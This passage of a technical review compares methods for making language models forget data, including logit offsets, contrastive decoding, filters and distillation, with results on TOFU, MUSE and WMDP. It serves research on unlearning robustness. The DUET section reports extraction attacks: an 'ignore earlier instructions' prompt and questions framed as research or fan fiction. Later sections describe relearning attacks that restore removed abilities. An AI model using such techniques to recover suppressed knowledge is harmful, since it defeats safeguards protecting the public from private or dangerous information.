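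Cong and colleagues explain that a small near set covers too little and a large one dilutes the correction. That could account for a gradual decline, but a drop from 79 to 4 whether the set shrinks or grows suggests that the method works only in a narrow range. In another of their ablations, replacing all 40 examples in the usual near set cut forget quality from 1.00 to 0.47 but reduced retained ROUGE-L only from 52.5 to 48.8. A developer without a benchmark could at least detect a collapse by testing the model on retained questions.

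EASE's advantage in retain data is also smaller than it looks. Cong and colleagues report that it needs a ninth as many retained examples as ULD and several other methods, 400 instead of 3,600. But the figure for ULD comes from their own runs, and Ji and colleagues ran ULD with 400 on the same task.

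## Steering a large model with the difference between two small ones

ULD's assistant learns ordinary English along with the forget set, so subtracting its logits penalises words like "of" as well as the forgotten facts. A second auxiliary model that has learned the same English but was not trained on the forget set can correct this, because taking the difference between the two models' logits cancels what they have in common. Both auxiliary models can be far smaller than the model they steer.

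### The pair formula

The unlearned model's logits are

l_unlearned = l_original + α · (l_clean − l_forget)

where l_forget comes from a small model trained on the forget set and l_clean from a small model that never saw it. The term in brackets is the *logit offset*, and α is the forgetting strength. A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that all tokens share, and softmax removes that constant. Exponentiating therefore turns the sum into a product:

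p_unlearned(y) ∝ p_original(y) · (p_clean(y) / p_forget(y))^α

The symbol ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. If both small models give a token the same probability, the ratio is 1 and only the rescaling changes the token's original probability.

One of TOFU's invented authors, Hina Ameen, writes about geology. Suppose the prompt is "Hina Ameen mainly writes about", α is 1, and the three models give these (made-up) probabilities:

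| Next word | Original | Clean | Forget-trained | Ratio | Original × ratio | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| geology | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| mythology | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| history | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The products add up to 1.10, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probability of "geology" would be 0.49 with α at 0.5 and 0.01 with α at 2.

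"Mythology" becomes the most likely output largely because the clean small model scores it highly. With ULD, the replacement comes from the original model's predictions, whereas a pair of models also adds the small clean model's predictions, which may be worse than the large model's.

### When the formula gives the retrained model

The ideal correction Δ is the original model's log-probability minus the retrained model's. If the two auxiliary models were the original and retrained models themselves, the formula with α = 1 would return the retrained model exactly, but nobody would then need it. *UCD* proves that a weaker condition is enough. The small models' difference only has to be proportional to the large models':

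log p_forget(y) − log p_clean(y) = m · Δ(y)

for every token y, with the same positive m. Setting α to 1/m then gives the retrained model's probabilities. The small models may react more weakly or more strongly to the forget set than a large model would, provided that they favour the same tokens in the same proportions.

The proof allows m to differ between prompts, but α would then have to differ too. In practice, developers choose one α for a whole task. Suppose α = 1 is right for the question about Hina Ameen, so that a retrained model would give "geology" a probability of 0.18, but another question needs α = 2. Using α = 2 for both would over-forget the answer to the first question, leaving "geology" at 0.01.

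*UCD* describes the condition as an intuition that is probably too strict to hold exactly. By Cong and colleagues' error bound, an error of up to 0.7 in estimating Δ, equivalent to misjudging a probability ratio by a factor of two, can make a token's final probability wrong by a factor of four.

### Offset unlearning

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, designed their method for large models whose parameters the developer can't change. They start with two identical copies of a small model, so the offset is zero for every prompt. One copy stays frozen. They train the other with an ordinary forgetting loss, but they compute the loss on the combined output of all three models:

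l_combined = l_large + α · (l_trained copy − l_frozen copy)

With gradient ascent, for example, each step changes the small model to lower the probability that the combination gives to the answers to be forgotten. The large model and the frozen copy never change, so the developer can run them once on the training data and store their logits.

This procedure doesn't need a clean model, but the offset is no longer tied to Δ and can be anything that satisfies the chosen loss. If that loss is gradient ascent, it still has no lower bound and still doesn't specify what the model should output instead.

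Huang and colleagues steered the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 with the 7-billion-parameter one, and removed 10 of TOFU's 200 authors. They tried four losses: gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation, and *relabelling*, which trains the model to answer questions about the forgotten authors with phrases such as "I don't have that information". To compare each loss fairly with direct fine-tuning of the large model, they adjusted the learning rates until every model's ROUGE-L on the forgotten authors was close to the retrained model's 38.9. ROUGE-L on the four question sets was:

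| Loss | Method | Forgotten authors | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Direct | 38.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 80.2 |
| | Offset | 38.6 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| Gradient difference | Direct | 38.9 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 80.4 |
| | Offset | 38.1 | 53.4 | 60.6 | 83.2 |
| KL minimisation | Direct | 39.8 | 53.0 | 55.8 | 83.3 |
| | Offset | 39.6 | 46.1 | 80.4 | 84.9 |
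| Relabelling | Direct | 38.1 | 85.0 | 82.5 | 87.7 |
| | Offset | 36.3 | 72.4 | 78.7 | 86.9 |
| *Retrained model* | | *38.9* | *95.8* | *89.5* | *85.5* |

The offset protected knowledge of real authors much better with gradient ascent and KL minimisation, but not with the other two losses. It did worse with all four losses on retained authors, the knowledge most similar to what was removed. The results for the two groups probably differ because the large model's own parameters don't change, so its knowledge of real authors is damaged only if the small model's predictions about them change. It may be harder for the small model to separate one invented author from another.

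The method does better when measured by the probabilities of the correct answers. With gradient ascent, the offset version gave forgotten answers an average probability of 15.2%, the same as the retrained model, while direct fine-tuning cut it to 3.4%. The offset version gave the retained authors' answers 26.1%, compared with 8.0% for direct fine-tuning and 97.7% for a retrained model. On four general benchmarks, the offset version scored higher in 12 of 16 comparisons, mostly by less than two points.

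Relabelling looks best in the table, but neither version forgot in the way a retrained model would. Both learned to write refusals in place of the original answers about forgotten authors, but still gave those answers a probability of more than 90%.

The offset also works only near the strength used in training. Huang and colleagues trained with α = 1 and then varied it. At 0.5, the model's answer was still that Hina Ameen writes about geology. At 1, the answer changed to mythology. At 2, the sentence no longer made sense, and at 5 it contained words that don't exist.

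Later tests by other researchers suggest that the method fails easily without careful tuning. In Merchant and Levy's comparison, offset unlearning removed the answers it was meant to forget but kept only 13% of the original model's utility. Cong and colleagues found that utility fell from 0.76 to 0.49, 0.00 and 0.03 when they removed 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors, respectively. Huang and colleagues had decided how far to take the unlearning by using the retrained model's ROUGE score, which a developer wouldn't have.

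Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CBD*, report that offset unlearning halved utility, yet the forgotten answers still had a probability of 75% after 10% of the authors had been removed. However, their formula subtracts the updated small model's logits where Huang and colleagues add them. This would make sense only if that model had learned to remember the forget set, so their figures may describe a different method.

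### Contrastive decoding with two fine-tuned models

*UCD* ("unlearning via contrastive decoding") uses no forgetting loss. The developer takes a small model that has never seen the forget set, fine-tunes one copy on the forget set and another on the retain set, and uses both in the pair formula. Both copies learn by ordinary training, so neither loss can grow without bound.

A variant called contrastive suppression sets the difference to zero wherever the clean model gives a token the higher probability. It can therefore lower logits but never raise them, like the ReLU in the Harry Potter formula.

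The main experiments steer Llama 2 13B with two 7B models. On TOFU's 5% task, contrastive decoding passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality, and on both the 5% and 10% tasks it had the best combination of forgetting and utility among the methods tested. The steered model can follow the retrained one closely. For example, when asked for the name of an author born in Baku in 1970, the original model gave the right name, Elvin Mammadov, while the retrained and steered models both gave the same invented name, "Leyla Qasimova". The clean small model may well have supplied that name, since it had trained on the same retained authors as the retrained model.

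*UCD* also reports higher utility than retraining, and attributes this to contrastive decoding's general tendency to improve text. The set-up offers two other explanations. First, the reference is weak. On the 10% task, the baseline model, apparently the retrained one, scored only 0.41 for ROUGE on the retained authors, although it should have been trained on them. Huang and colleagues' retrained model, also a 13B Llama 2, scored 0.96 on a similar task. Second, the clean copy has learned about the retained authors, while the copy trained only on the forget set has not. The offset therefore makes correct answers about retained authors more likely, although ideally it would be close to zero for those answers.

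The results on MUSE News are easier to interpret:

| Model | Verbatim memorisation | Privacy leakage | Knowledge memorisation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 21.0 | 0 | 38.1 | 46.2 |
| Contrastive decoding, α = 1 | 20.5 | 9.6 | 36.4 | 43.9 |
| Contrastive decoding, α = 0.5 | 26.9 | −99.9 | 41.0 | 45.7 |
| Contrastive suppression | 27.1 | −80.4 | 39.8 | 46.7 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 1.0 | 64.6 | 28.8 | 34.3 |

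With α = 1, contrastive decoding gives results close to retraining on every measure. Its privacy leakage is just outside MUSE's acceptable range of ±5%, though the leakage varied by several points between random seeds. NPO over-forgets, and its utility is about a quarter lower than the retrained model's.

The knowledge score is a weaker test here than usual. It was 44.3 with α at 0.01, which hardly changes the model, so there were only about six points to remove. Privacy leakage distinguishes between values of α much better. It rose from almost the lowest possible value at α = 0.5 to slightly positive at α = 1, while the other scores changed modestly. The experiments tried only four values of α, the highest being 1, so a finer search might find a better one. But without a retrained model, a developer wouldn't know which value to pick.

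### Divergence Decoding

Merchant and Levy presented a very similar method, Divergence Decoding, at ICML 2026. Their linear rule is the pair formula. They also propose a rank-based rule, which compares the two small models' logits for each token, bans the k tokens whose logits most exceed the clean model's, and leaves the original model's other logits unchanged. For privacy tests that can't handle a probability of zero, they don't ban the k tokens but lower their logits to that of the original model's kth most likely token.

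On MUSE, they trained one small model on the forget set and the other on the retain set, as in *UCD*. On TOFU's 10% task, the retain set is nine times the size of the forget set, so two models trained this way would differ for reasons unrelated to the forgotten authors. They therefore trained one 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on both sets and another on the retain set alone. These are small counterparts of the original and retrained models, so they should come closer to meeting the proportionality condition.

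The original model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Merchant and Levy scored it with OpenUnlearning, a framework for running unlearning benchmarks, which combines forgetting, privacy and utility into one harmonic mean. Higher is better in every column, and utility is relative to the original model:

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
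| Divergence Decoding, linear (α = 1.5) | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Divergence Decoding, rank-based (k = 20) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Gradient difference | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| ULD | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Offset unlearning | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

The linear rule matches the retrained model almost exactly, and no other published method in the comparison scored above 0.67. The rank-based rule has a higher combined score than retraining only because extra forgetting raises the benchmark score. By the usual standard it forgets too much, so the linear rule's result is better. ULD did far worse here than in Ji and colleagues' own experiments, possibly because of differences in tuning or in the data used to train the assistant.

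The linear rule also works across a wide range of strengths. Utility was still 0.97 at α = 2.5 and 0.82 at α = 4, whereas offset unlearning produced nonsense at twice its training strength. One likely reason is that both small models in Divergence Decoding are ordinary, fluent language models. Neither has learned to avoid correct answers above all else, so exaggerating their difference does less harm.

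The privacy score is more sensitive to α. It was 0.53 at α = 1, peaked at 0.96 at α = 1.4 and fell to 0.73 at α = 2. A developer could therefore choose α loosely just to suppress an answer, but would need to choose it precisely to hide that the data was in the training set. Over-forgetting can also distort forecasts. In an example from Merchant and Levy, an analyst who wants to know what a model would have predicted before the 2008 financial crisis needs it to forget the crisis. If people at the time put the chance of a recession at 20%, a model that forgot too much would give a lower estimate, making a trading strategy look better or worse than it was.

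Divergence Decoding had a much smaller advantage on MUSE News. It did slightly better than the strongest other methods on knowledge memorisation and worse than some of them on verbatim memorisation. Merchant and Levy suggest that the small models help most when a question requires some understanding, while a simple filter can catch text copied word for word. The rank-based rule suppressed verbatim text better, and the linear rule did slightly better on questions. Divergence Decoding still performed well with larger forget sets and repeated unlearning requests, but so did every other method they tested except gradient difference.

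### How small and how different the pair can be

Tripling the size of the auxiliary models hardly helped on TOFU. With 3-billion-parameter models, the linear rule's best score rose from 0.78 to 0.79, and the rank-based rule's stayed at 0.85. The best α fell from 1.5 to 1.2, which fits the proportionality condition if larger models react to the forget set more like the original model did and so need less amplification. On MUSE, going from 1.3 to 2.7 billion parameters brought a clearer gain, whereas the best α for questions rose from 0.8 to 1.0.

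At the other extreme, Merchant and Levy replaced both neural networks with trigram models. A trigram model is a table of how often each token follows the two tokens before it, so using one takes almost no compute. These tables did surprisingly well on parts of MUSE but failed almost completely on TOFU. Merchant and Levy found that most of the MUSE questions the tables handled well closely resembled the training text. This is to be expected, because two tokens can be enough to match a memorised sentence, but in a reworded question about an author, the last two tokens rarely identify the author. Merchant and Levy recommend trigrams for stopping a model from reciting protected text.

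Like ULD, the pair formula normally needs models that share a vocabulary. Merchant and Levy built a bridge for auxiliary models that use a different one. It turns each of the small model's tokens back into text and looks for a token with the same text in the large model's vocabulary. If none exists, it shortens the text until it finds a match. They tested the bridge with small models from three other families:

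| Auxiliary models | TOFU, linear rule | TOFU, rank-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (same vocabulary) | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Merchant and Levy describe these pairs as close to the original pair and still competitive with other methods. That may be fair for MUSE, but on TOFU the best of them scored 0.59, below both NPO and plain gradient ascent (0.63). Mismatched vocabularies are one possible cause. Another is that models from different families may change differently when fine-tuned on the same data, which would break the proportionality condition.

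The formula applies to any model that samples from a probability distribution, so Merchant and Levy also tried it on a transformer that generates images. They assigned half of the dog breeds in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, to the forget set at random and the other half to the retain set. They then fine-tuned a copy of the generator on each half. Another model judged whether the generated pictures showed the requested breed:

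| Setting | Retained breeds | Forgotten breeds |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 96% | 97% |
| Linear, α = 1 | 96% | 20% |
| Linear, α = 5 | 96% | 1% |
| Rank-based, k = 20 | 96% | 77% |
| Rank-based, k = 250 | 95% | 20% |

The retained breeds were unaffected, although they are the closest relatives of the forgotten ones. For forgotten breeds, pictures generated at α = 5 looked worse. A judge preferred them to the unsteered model's pictures 31% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. Merchant and Levy call this evidence preliminary. They had no retrained generator for comparison. The auxiliary models were also the same size as the model they steered, so the experiment doesn't show that a small image model can guide a large one.

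### Where a clean model comes from

The strong results of contrastive decoding and Divergence Decoding depend on a small model that lacks the forgotten knowledge. If the supposedly clean model also has that knowledge, the offset mostly disappears. In the example about Hina Ameen, suppose the clean model gave the three words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 instead of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The probability of "Geology" would then fall only from 0.80 to 0.67, and the large model would still give the forgotten answer.

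A clean model is easy to get for TOFU and MUSE News. The authors in TOFU are invented, and its developers' framework supplies small models trained without the forget set. Merchant and Levy used these models. The BBC articles in MUSE News are newer than Llama 2's training data, so every Llama 2 model is clean to begin with. *UCD* omits MUSE Books, which uses the Harry Potter books, because Llama 2's training data included a great deal about them.

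In most real deletion requests, as in the Harry Potter case, the material was part of pretraining, and every small model the developer has on hand was probably trained on much the same web pages. Fine-tuning such a model on retained text doesn't undo that training. The developer would have to filter the material, including copies and long quotations, out of a corpus and pretrain a small model on what remains.

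That takes far less compute than retraining the large model, and one clean model could serve many requests if its training text were chosen well. A developer might pretrain it only on licensed and out-of-copyright text, then train a copy of it on the forget set for each request. The analyst who wants to forget the 2008 crisis could use a small model trained on text from before that year. But a narrow corpus leaves out much more than the forget set. A retrained large model would still learn from reviews and news articles that Harry Potter is a wizard. If the clean small model hasn't learned this and the copy trained on the books has, the offset suppresses the fact even though it also appears outside the books.

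*UCD* tests a substitute for the clean model, namely a model from which NPO has already removed the forget set. On TOFU, this improved forget quality over NPO alone without reducing utility. The results on MUSE News were mixed:

| Model | Knowledge memorisation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 38.1 | 46.2 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 28.8 | 34.3 |
| Same, as the clean model in contrastive decoding | 25.5 | 28.1 |
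| Same, as the clean model in contrastive suppression | 36.1 | 39.3 |

*UCD* counts both combinations as improvements over NPO. Contrastive decoding, however, moved both scores further from the retrained model's, because NPO had already forgotten too much and the offset increased the forgetting. Contrastive suppression brought both scores closer to the retrained model's, perhaps because it ignores the tokens that the damaged model favours. The pair formula gave no meaningful benefit with substitutes from gradient ascent or gradient difference, which had damaged the model more.

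The image experiment suggests that the clean model may not always have to be perfectly clean. Merchant and Levy made theirs by taking the original generator, which had already seen all the breeds, and fine-tuning it on the retained half. The steering still worked, presumably because the copy trained on the forgotten breeds became much more likely to draw them than the clean copy. Eldan and Russinovich relied on a similar contrast between two models that both knew the Harry Potter books, and found it weakest where both were already certain of the answer. Two copies of an image generator may be able to differ more than two copies of a language model that has memorised a name.

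Offset unlearning and EASE avoid the requirement. EASE cuts both of its assistants from the original model, and its correction depends on which retained examples its similarity score selects as neighbours. Offset unlearning trains its small model to forget, and its correction depends on the forgetting loss.

### Models reachable only through an API

Every method in this family adds numbers to the large model's logits, so the developer needs those logits for the whole vocabulary. Huang and colleagues, who had closed models in mind, noted that companies had begun to restrict access to logits. A business that uses a model through an API often receives only the finished text. Even with full access, these methods achieve only what the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classes as behavioural suppression.

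Xie and colleagues use the difference between two small models for another purpose. Their method, Controlled Behavioral Divergence (CBD), decides which prompts the large model should answer at all:

1. Take two copies of a small model that has never trained on the forget set, and freeze one as the *reference*.
2. Train the other, the *probe*, to predict the forget set while matching the reference on the retain set.
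3. For each new prompt, measure the average KL divergence between the two models' predictions, taken in both directions.
4. If the divergence is above a threshold, return the reference model's answer. Otherwise, send the prompt to the large model.

Forgotten and retained questions can look almost identical. TOFU contains questions about two LGBTQ+ authors born in Tehran, one in November 1972 and the other in September 1976, but only the first author is in the forget set. A probe that learns to react to the wording will divert both questions.

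Xie and colleagues therefore estimate which directions in the probe's parameter space change its predictions most on the forget set relative to the retain set, and allow forgetting updates only along those directions. On TOFU's 10% task, this restriction gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.96 for telling the two kinds of question apart. A simpler restriction that only protected the retain set gave 0.48, about chance. At the chosen threshold, the system diverted 93% of questions about forgotten authors and 3% of the others.

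With this filter, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost almost no utility (from 75.4 to 74.9), because most retained questions reached it unchanged. Its answers about the forgotten authors were also similar to a retrained model's, with a ROUGE-L of 38.2 against 39.9. Neither result is surprising, since the reference is TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that was never trained on text about the invented authors.

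Xie and colleagues also tested the filter on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Accuracy fell from 51.0% to 25.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. TinyLlama would probably do little better than guessing on these questions however it was trained, so the drop mainly measures how many of them the filter caught. The side effects were worse than on TOFU. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 59.0% to 52.7% because the filter also sent some harmless questions to the much weaker model.

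CBD needs a clean small model too, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have picked up related knowledge in pretraining. The large model also retains all its original knowledge. The 7% of questions about forgotten authors that the filter misses go to the original model, as does any question from someone who can bypass the filter.

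## Training the guidance into a single model

Logit subtraction, logit offsets and filters such as CBD don't change the large model's parameters, and they need their auxiliary models every time anyone uses it. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *UNDIAL* that storing an auxiliary model trained to memorise the forget set also creates a new risk of exposure, because that model contains the data that was meant to disappear.

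Distillation can remove the need for these extra parts. The developer trains a single student model to reproduce the corrected output, then deletes the rest. Four recent designs produce that output in different ways. Three start the student from the original model's weights, while the fourth damages those weights first.

### UNDIAL: lowering one logit

UNDIAL's teacher is a frozen copy of the original model. For each token of the forget set, the method lowers the logit of the true next token by a fixed amount γ and trains the student on the result:

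target = softmax(l_original − γ · e)

L_UNDIAL = Σ H(target, p_student)

Here e is 1 for the true next token and 0 for every other token, H is the cross-entropy, and the sum runs over the tokens of the forget set. Because the target is fixed, the loss reaches its minimum when the student matches it, as with the incompetent teacher. Dong and colleagues classify UNDIAL as direct fine-tuning, but unlike gradient ascent or NPO, it gives the student a complete distribution to match.

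Suppose that after "Harry Potter's two best friends are" the original model gives "Ron" a probability of 0.95 and "Hermione" 0.04. With γ at 3, UNDIAL's target probability for "Ron" is 0.49. With γ at 10, it is below 0.001, and the target for "Hermione" rises to 0.80. Eldan and Russinovich had described the same problem for gradient ascent. UNDIAL's target is stable, but it doesn't estimate what a retrained model would predict.

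Dong and colleagues first tested the method on 15,000 passages that the GPT-Neo models are known to have memorised. *Extraction likelihood* measures how many three-token sequences in the model's continuation also occur in the real one. MAUVE, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely generated text resembles human text. The results for the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, were:

| Method | Extraction likelihood | MAUVE | Perplexity |
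|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.202 | 0.72 | 17 |
| Subtracting a memorising model's logits | 0.089 | 0.33 | 52 |
| NPO, one epoch | 0.114 | 0.69 | 27 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.67 | 33 |
| NPO, two epochs | 0.038 | 0.03 | 18 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.45 | 66 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 30 | 0.013 | 0.44 | 65 |

With mild forgetting, NPO and UNDIAL perform about equally. One more epoch ruins NPO's text, whereas tripling UNDIAL's strength, γ, from 10 to 30 changes almost nothing because the target for the true token is already close to zero. UNDIAL still almost quadruples perplexity at γ = 10. Its loss penalises "of" and "the" as heavily as a name, and a variant that trains only on nouns or named entities gave a better balance between forgetting and text quality. Larger models also lost less text quality. At γ = 10, the 2.7-billion-parameter model's extraction likelihood fell from 0.389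 to 0.089, while its MAUVE score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77.

On MUSE News, UNDIAL's utility stayed above 0.4 through a series of unlearning requests, without a retain set. Dong and colleagues contrast this with published results in which every baseline collapsed. Merchant and Levy later found that most baselines handled repeated requests, so the contrast may be partly due to tuning. The UNDIAL runs also used small LoRA adapters, which limit how much training can change a model.

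Others have found that UNDIAL preserves a model's utility but unlearns weakly. When Merchant and Levy tested it on TOFU's 10% task, it had the highest utility score of any method (1.07) but a privacy score of only 0.43. Its combined score was 0.60, against 0.67 for NPO.

### DUET: a teacher with an instruction

A cheap way to make a model withhold something is to ask it to. Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, use as teacher the original model with an instruction in its prompt to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. The student starts as the same model and sees the question without the instruction. Its loss is

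L_DUET = Σ_x Σ_i Huber(l_student(i | x), l_original(i | instruction + x))

where x runs over questions from both the forget set and the retain set, and i runs over the 1,000 tokens to which the teacher gives the highest logits. The Huber loss is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones, so a few extreme logits can't dominate. The same loss covers forgetting and retention, because the instruction should leave the teacher's answers to unrelated questions alone.

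The student matches only the first token of the answer. If the answer begins with "Unfortunately" instead of "Ron", the rest will probably be a refusal. Distilling whole answers at the same learning rate made the student forget slightly less and lowered MMLU accuracy from 61.5% to 55.9%.

DUET needs questions but no answers, and very few of them. For Harry Potter, Zhong and colleagues used 100 forget questions and 100 retain questions, about 2,200 tokens in total, while the novels run to some 1.4 million. They then tried other teachers for the same student, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The forget and retained scores are ROUGE-L overlaps with the correct answers:

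| Teacher | Forget score | Retained knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Original model, no unlearning* | *32.13* | *84.29* | *61.5* |
| Original model with instruction | 4.27 | 78.33 | 61.5 |
| Model unlearned by gradient ascent | 17.40 | 42.86 | 54.5 |
| Same, imitated only on the forget set | 18.04 | 77.82 | 57.6 |
| Gradient ascent, NPO and instruction, averaged | 7.94 | 58.58 | 45.4 |
| Three differently worded instructions, averaged | 8.32 | 81.02 | 60.1 |

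The gradient-ascent teacher had lost much of its general ability, and its student copied the damage. Training the student to imitate it only on the forget set mostly solved that problem, but the student still forgot much less than DUET's. The first-token loss may be partly responsible, because it captures a refusal, which shows in the first word, but misses any errors that a broken model makes later in its answer. The comparison therefore shows that the prompted teacher suits DUET, but it is weaker evidence about teachers in general.

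The teacher's instruction has to fit the task. A teacher told to answer no questions produced a student with a forget score of 15.65 and a retained score of 50.54. The learning rate also matters. On a larger set of 500 questions, a third of the usual rate left the forget score at 24.8, and a little over twice the usual rate cut the retained score to 52.8. Results on other models were less striking. The forget score fell from 30.0 to 14.2 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and from 48.4 to 19.6 for Mistral 7B.

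Zhong and colleagues want the model to refuse clearly rather than answer as a retrained model would. MUSE's retrained model, which has a different base model, scores about 30 on questions about the books, so a score of 4 is over-forgetting by that standard.

They also tested whether the information to be forgotten is harder to extract from the student than from the teacher. When a prompt told both to ignore earlier instructions, the teacher's forget score on the 500 questions rose from 4.5 to 37.6, while the student's rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. This test is easy on the student because it has no instruction to ignore. When the questions were framed as academic research or fan fiction, the student gave the answer in 36% of attempts, only slightly better than the 40% for a model trained with gradient ascent.

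### Distilling the three-model system

Merchant and Levy's distilled version of Divergence Decoding takes its target from the large model and the two small ones together. With l_combined for the logits that the pair formula produces, the loss is

L = T² · KL(softmax(l_student / T) ‖ softmax(l_combined / T))

averaged over the forget set. The temperature T flattens both distributions when it is above 1, so that less likely tokens count for more, and the factor T² keeps the gradients from shrinking as a result. The best setting on TOFU was T = 1.5.

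The student keeps 95% of the original model's utility without training on any retained text. A likely reason is that the forget set contains plenty of ordinary English. The two small models' logits should cancel out on words like "of" and "the", so the loss trains the student to match the original model's predictions on those words. UNDIAL lacks this protection because it lowers the true token's logit at every position.

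On TOFU's 10% task, distillation lost a little of what the three-model system achieved:

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Three models together | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Distilled into one model | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Of the four designs, this one has the training target closest to the retrained model's predictions. Most of its advantage over NPO is in privacy. It still needs a clean small model, but only during training. Whether distillation is worth the compute depends on how heavily people will use the model. Good settings for the learning rate and temperature were harder to find on MUSE News.

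Merchant and Levy offer two pieces of evidence that the distilled model does more than hide the answer. Before training, they measured the gradient of the distillation loss in each layer. It was spread through the whole network and peaked in the middle layers, where earlier research suggests that models often store facts. They also sampled many answers to each question, and the forgotten facts appeared no more often than in a retrained model's answers. But the gradient only shows where the loss would change the weights, so it doesn't establish what those changes erase, and repeated sampling still examines only the model's output.

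### Perfect imitation and quick relearning

All three methods assume that a student which answers like the teacher has become like the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption under ideal conditions in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Their teacher had never seen the unwanted data, and they trained the student long enough to copy it almost perfectly.

They ran the experiment on two abilities. In one, a 100-million-parameter language model learned English and Korean from a billion tokens of each, and had to forget Korean. In the other, a 300-million-parameter model learned four kinds of arithmetic and had to forget multiplication and division. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later retrospective, sets out the procedure in five steps:

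1. Train an original model on both the wanted and the unwanted data.
2. Train a second model on the wanted data alone. This is the retrained model, which Lee and colleagues call the oracle.
3. Train the original model to match the retrained model's outputs until the two behave almost identically.
4. Train a network with random initial weights to match the same outputs.
5. Train all three resulting models (the two students and the retrained model) on the unwanted data and compare how fast they pick it up.

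Both students learned to match the teacher on Korean and English text, with the KL divergence approaching zero in each case. The experiment ended with a *relearning attack* of 500 training steps. For Korean, the attack used about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean text in the original training. Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates and kept the best result for the attacker at each point.

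The student that started as the original model regained Korean quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the retrained model. The same gap appeared with multiplication and division, and at every learning rate.

The two students had the same teacher and loss and ended up with nearly the same outputs, but they started from different weights. Small remaining differences from the teacher can't easily explain the result, because the randomly initialized student had them too. Many different parameter settings produce the same outputs on a given body of text, and training that starts from the original model tends to settle on one close to where it started. This training can keep stored knowledge from affecting the output without removing it, and a little more training then lets it affect the output again.

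Improving the teacher therefore can't solve this problem. Much of the research on incompetent teachers, held-out references, assistants and model pairs tries to estimate the retrained model's predictions more accurately. Lee and colleagues' teacher had no such error, and the ability still came back. Any method that starts from the original weights and trains only on outputs, including UNDIAL, DUET and distilled Divergence Decoding, can fail in the same way. The earlier finding that a new final layer could recover a class removed by Bad Teacher fits this account.

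How much this matters depends on who can train the model. Matching the retrained model's outputs may be enough if a company offers only text through an API and wants to stop the model from repeating a private address. It isn't enough if anyone can download the weights and the aim is to remove knowledge of pathogens. The experiment also concerned broad abilities in small models. Korean made up half of the training data, and relearning from a small sample restored skill on Korean text outside that sample. The test is harder to interpret for an isolated fact, because an attacker who trains the model on the fact must already know it.

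### Why a fresh student does better

Lee and colleagues then replaced the retrained model with models unlearned by ordinary methods, and distilled their outputs into networks with random weights. They made one teacher with gradient difference, one with a method that pushes predictions on the forget set towards a uniform distribution, and one with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text in a random direction. All three teachers quickly relearned the unwanted ability. Their students resisted relearning much better, in some cases almost as well as the retrained model.

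The teacher still holds the knowledge, but the student receives only the teacher's outputs. After the uniform method, the teacher's average loss on Korean text was 12.38, close to the 12.45 or so that would come from spreading the probability evenly over the model's roughly 256,000 tokens, so its outputs contain almost no information about Korean. The experiments with incompetent teachers found that a uniform target imitates a retrained model poorly, but here its lack of information keeps the teacher's knowledge of Korean from reaching the student.

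The student also inherits the teacher's weaknesses. On arithmetic, the teacher unlearned with RMU scored 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the forgotten operations, while the one unlearned with the uniform method scored 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's student was also less resistant to relearning.

Random weights may not block every kind of transfer. In *subliminal learning*, a student picks up a hidden trait from a teacher's outputs even when the outputs seem unrelated to it. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes a theory that this happens when the student starts close enough to the teacher, which would be another argument for fresh weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that traits can also pass between models with different initial weights, training data and architectures. Those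 traits were preferences rather than suppressed abilities, and Lee and colleagues' students relearned Korean slowly, which suggests that little of it was transferred.

### UNDO: paying for robustness with compute

Training a student from random weights takes about as much compute as retraining, but it requires less labelling. To filter the training data, a developer must find every unwanted document, whereas the unlearning step needs labels for only about 0.01% of the data and the distillation runs on unlabelled text.

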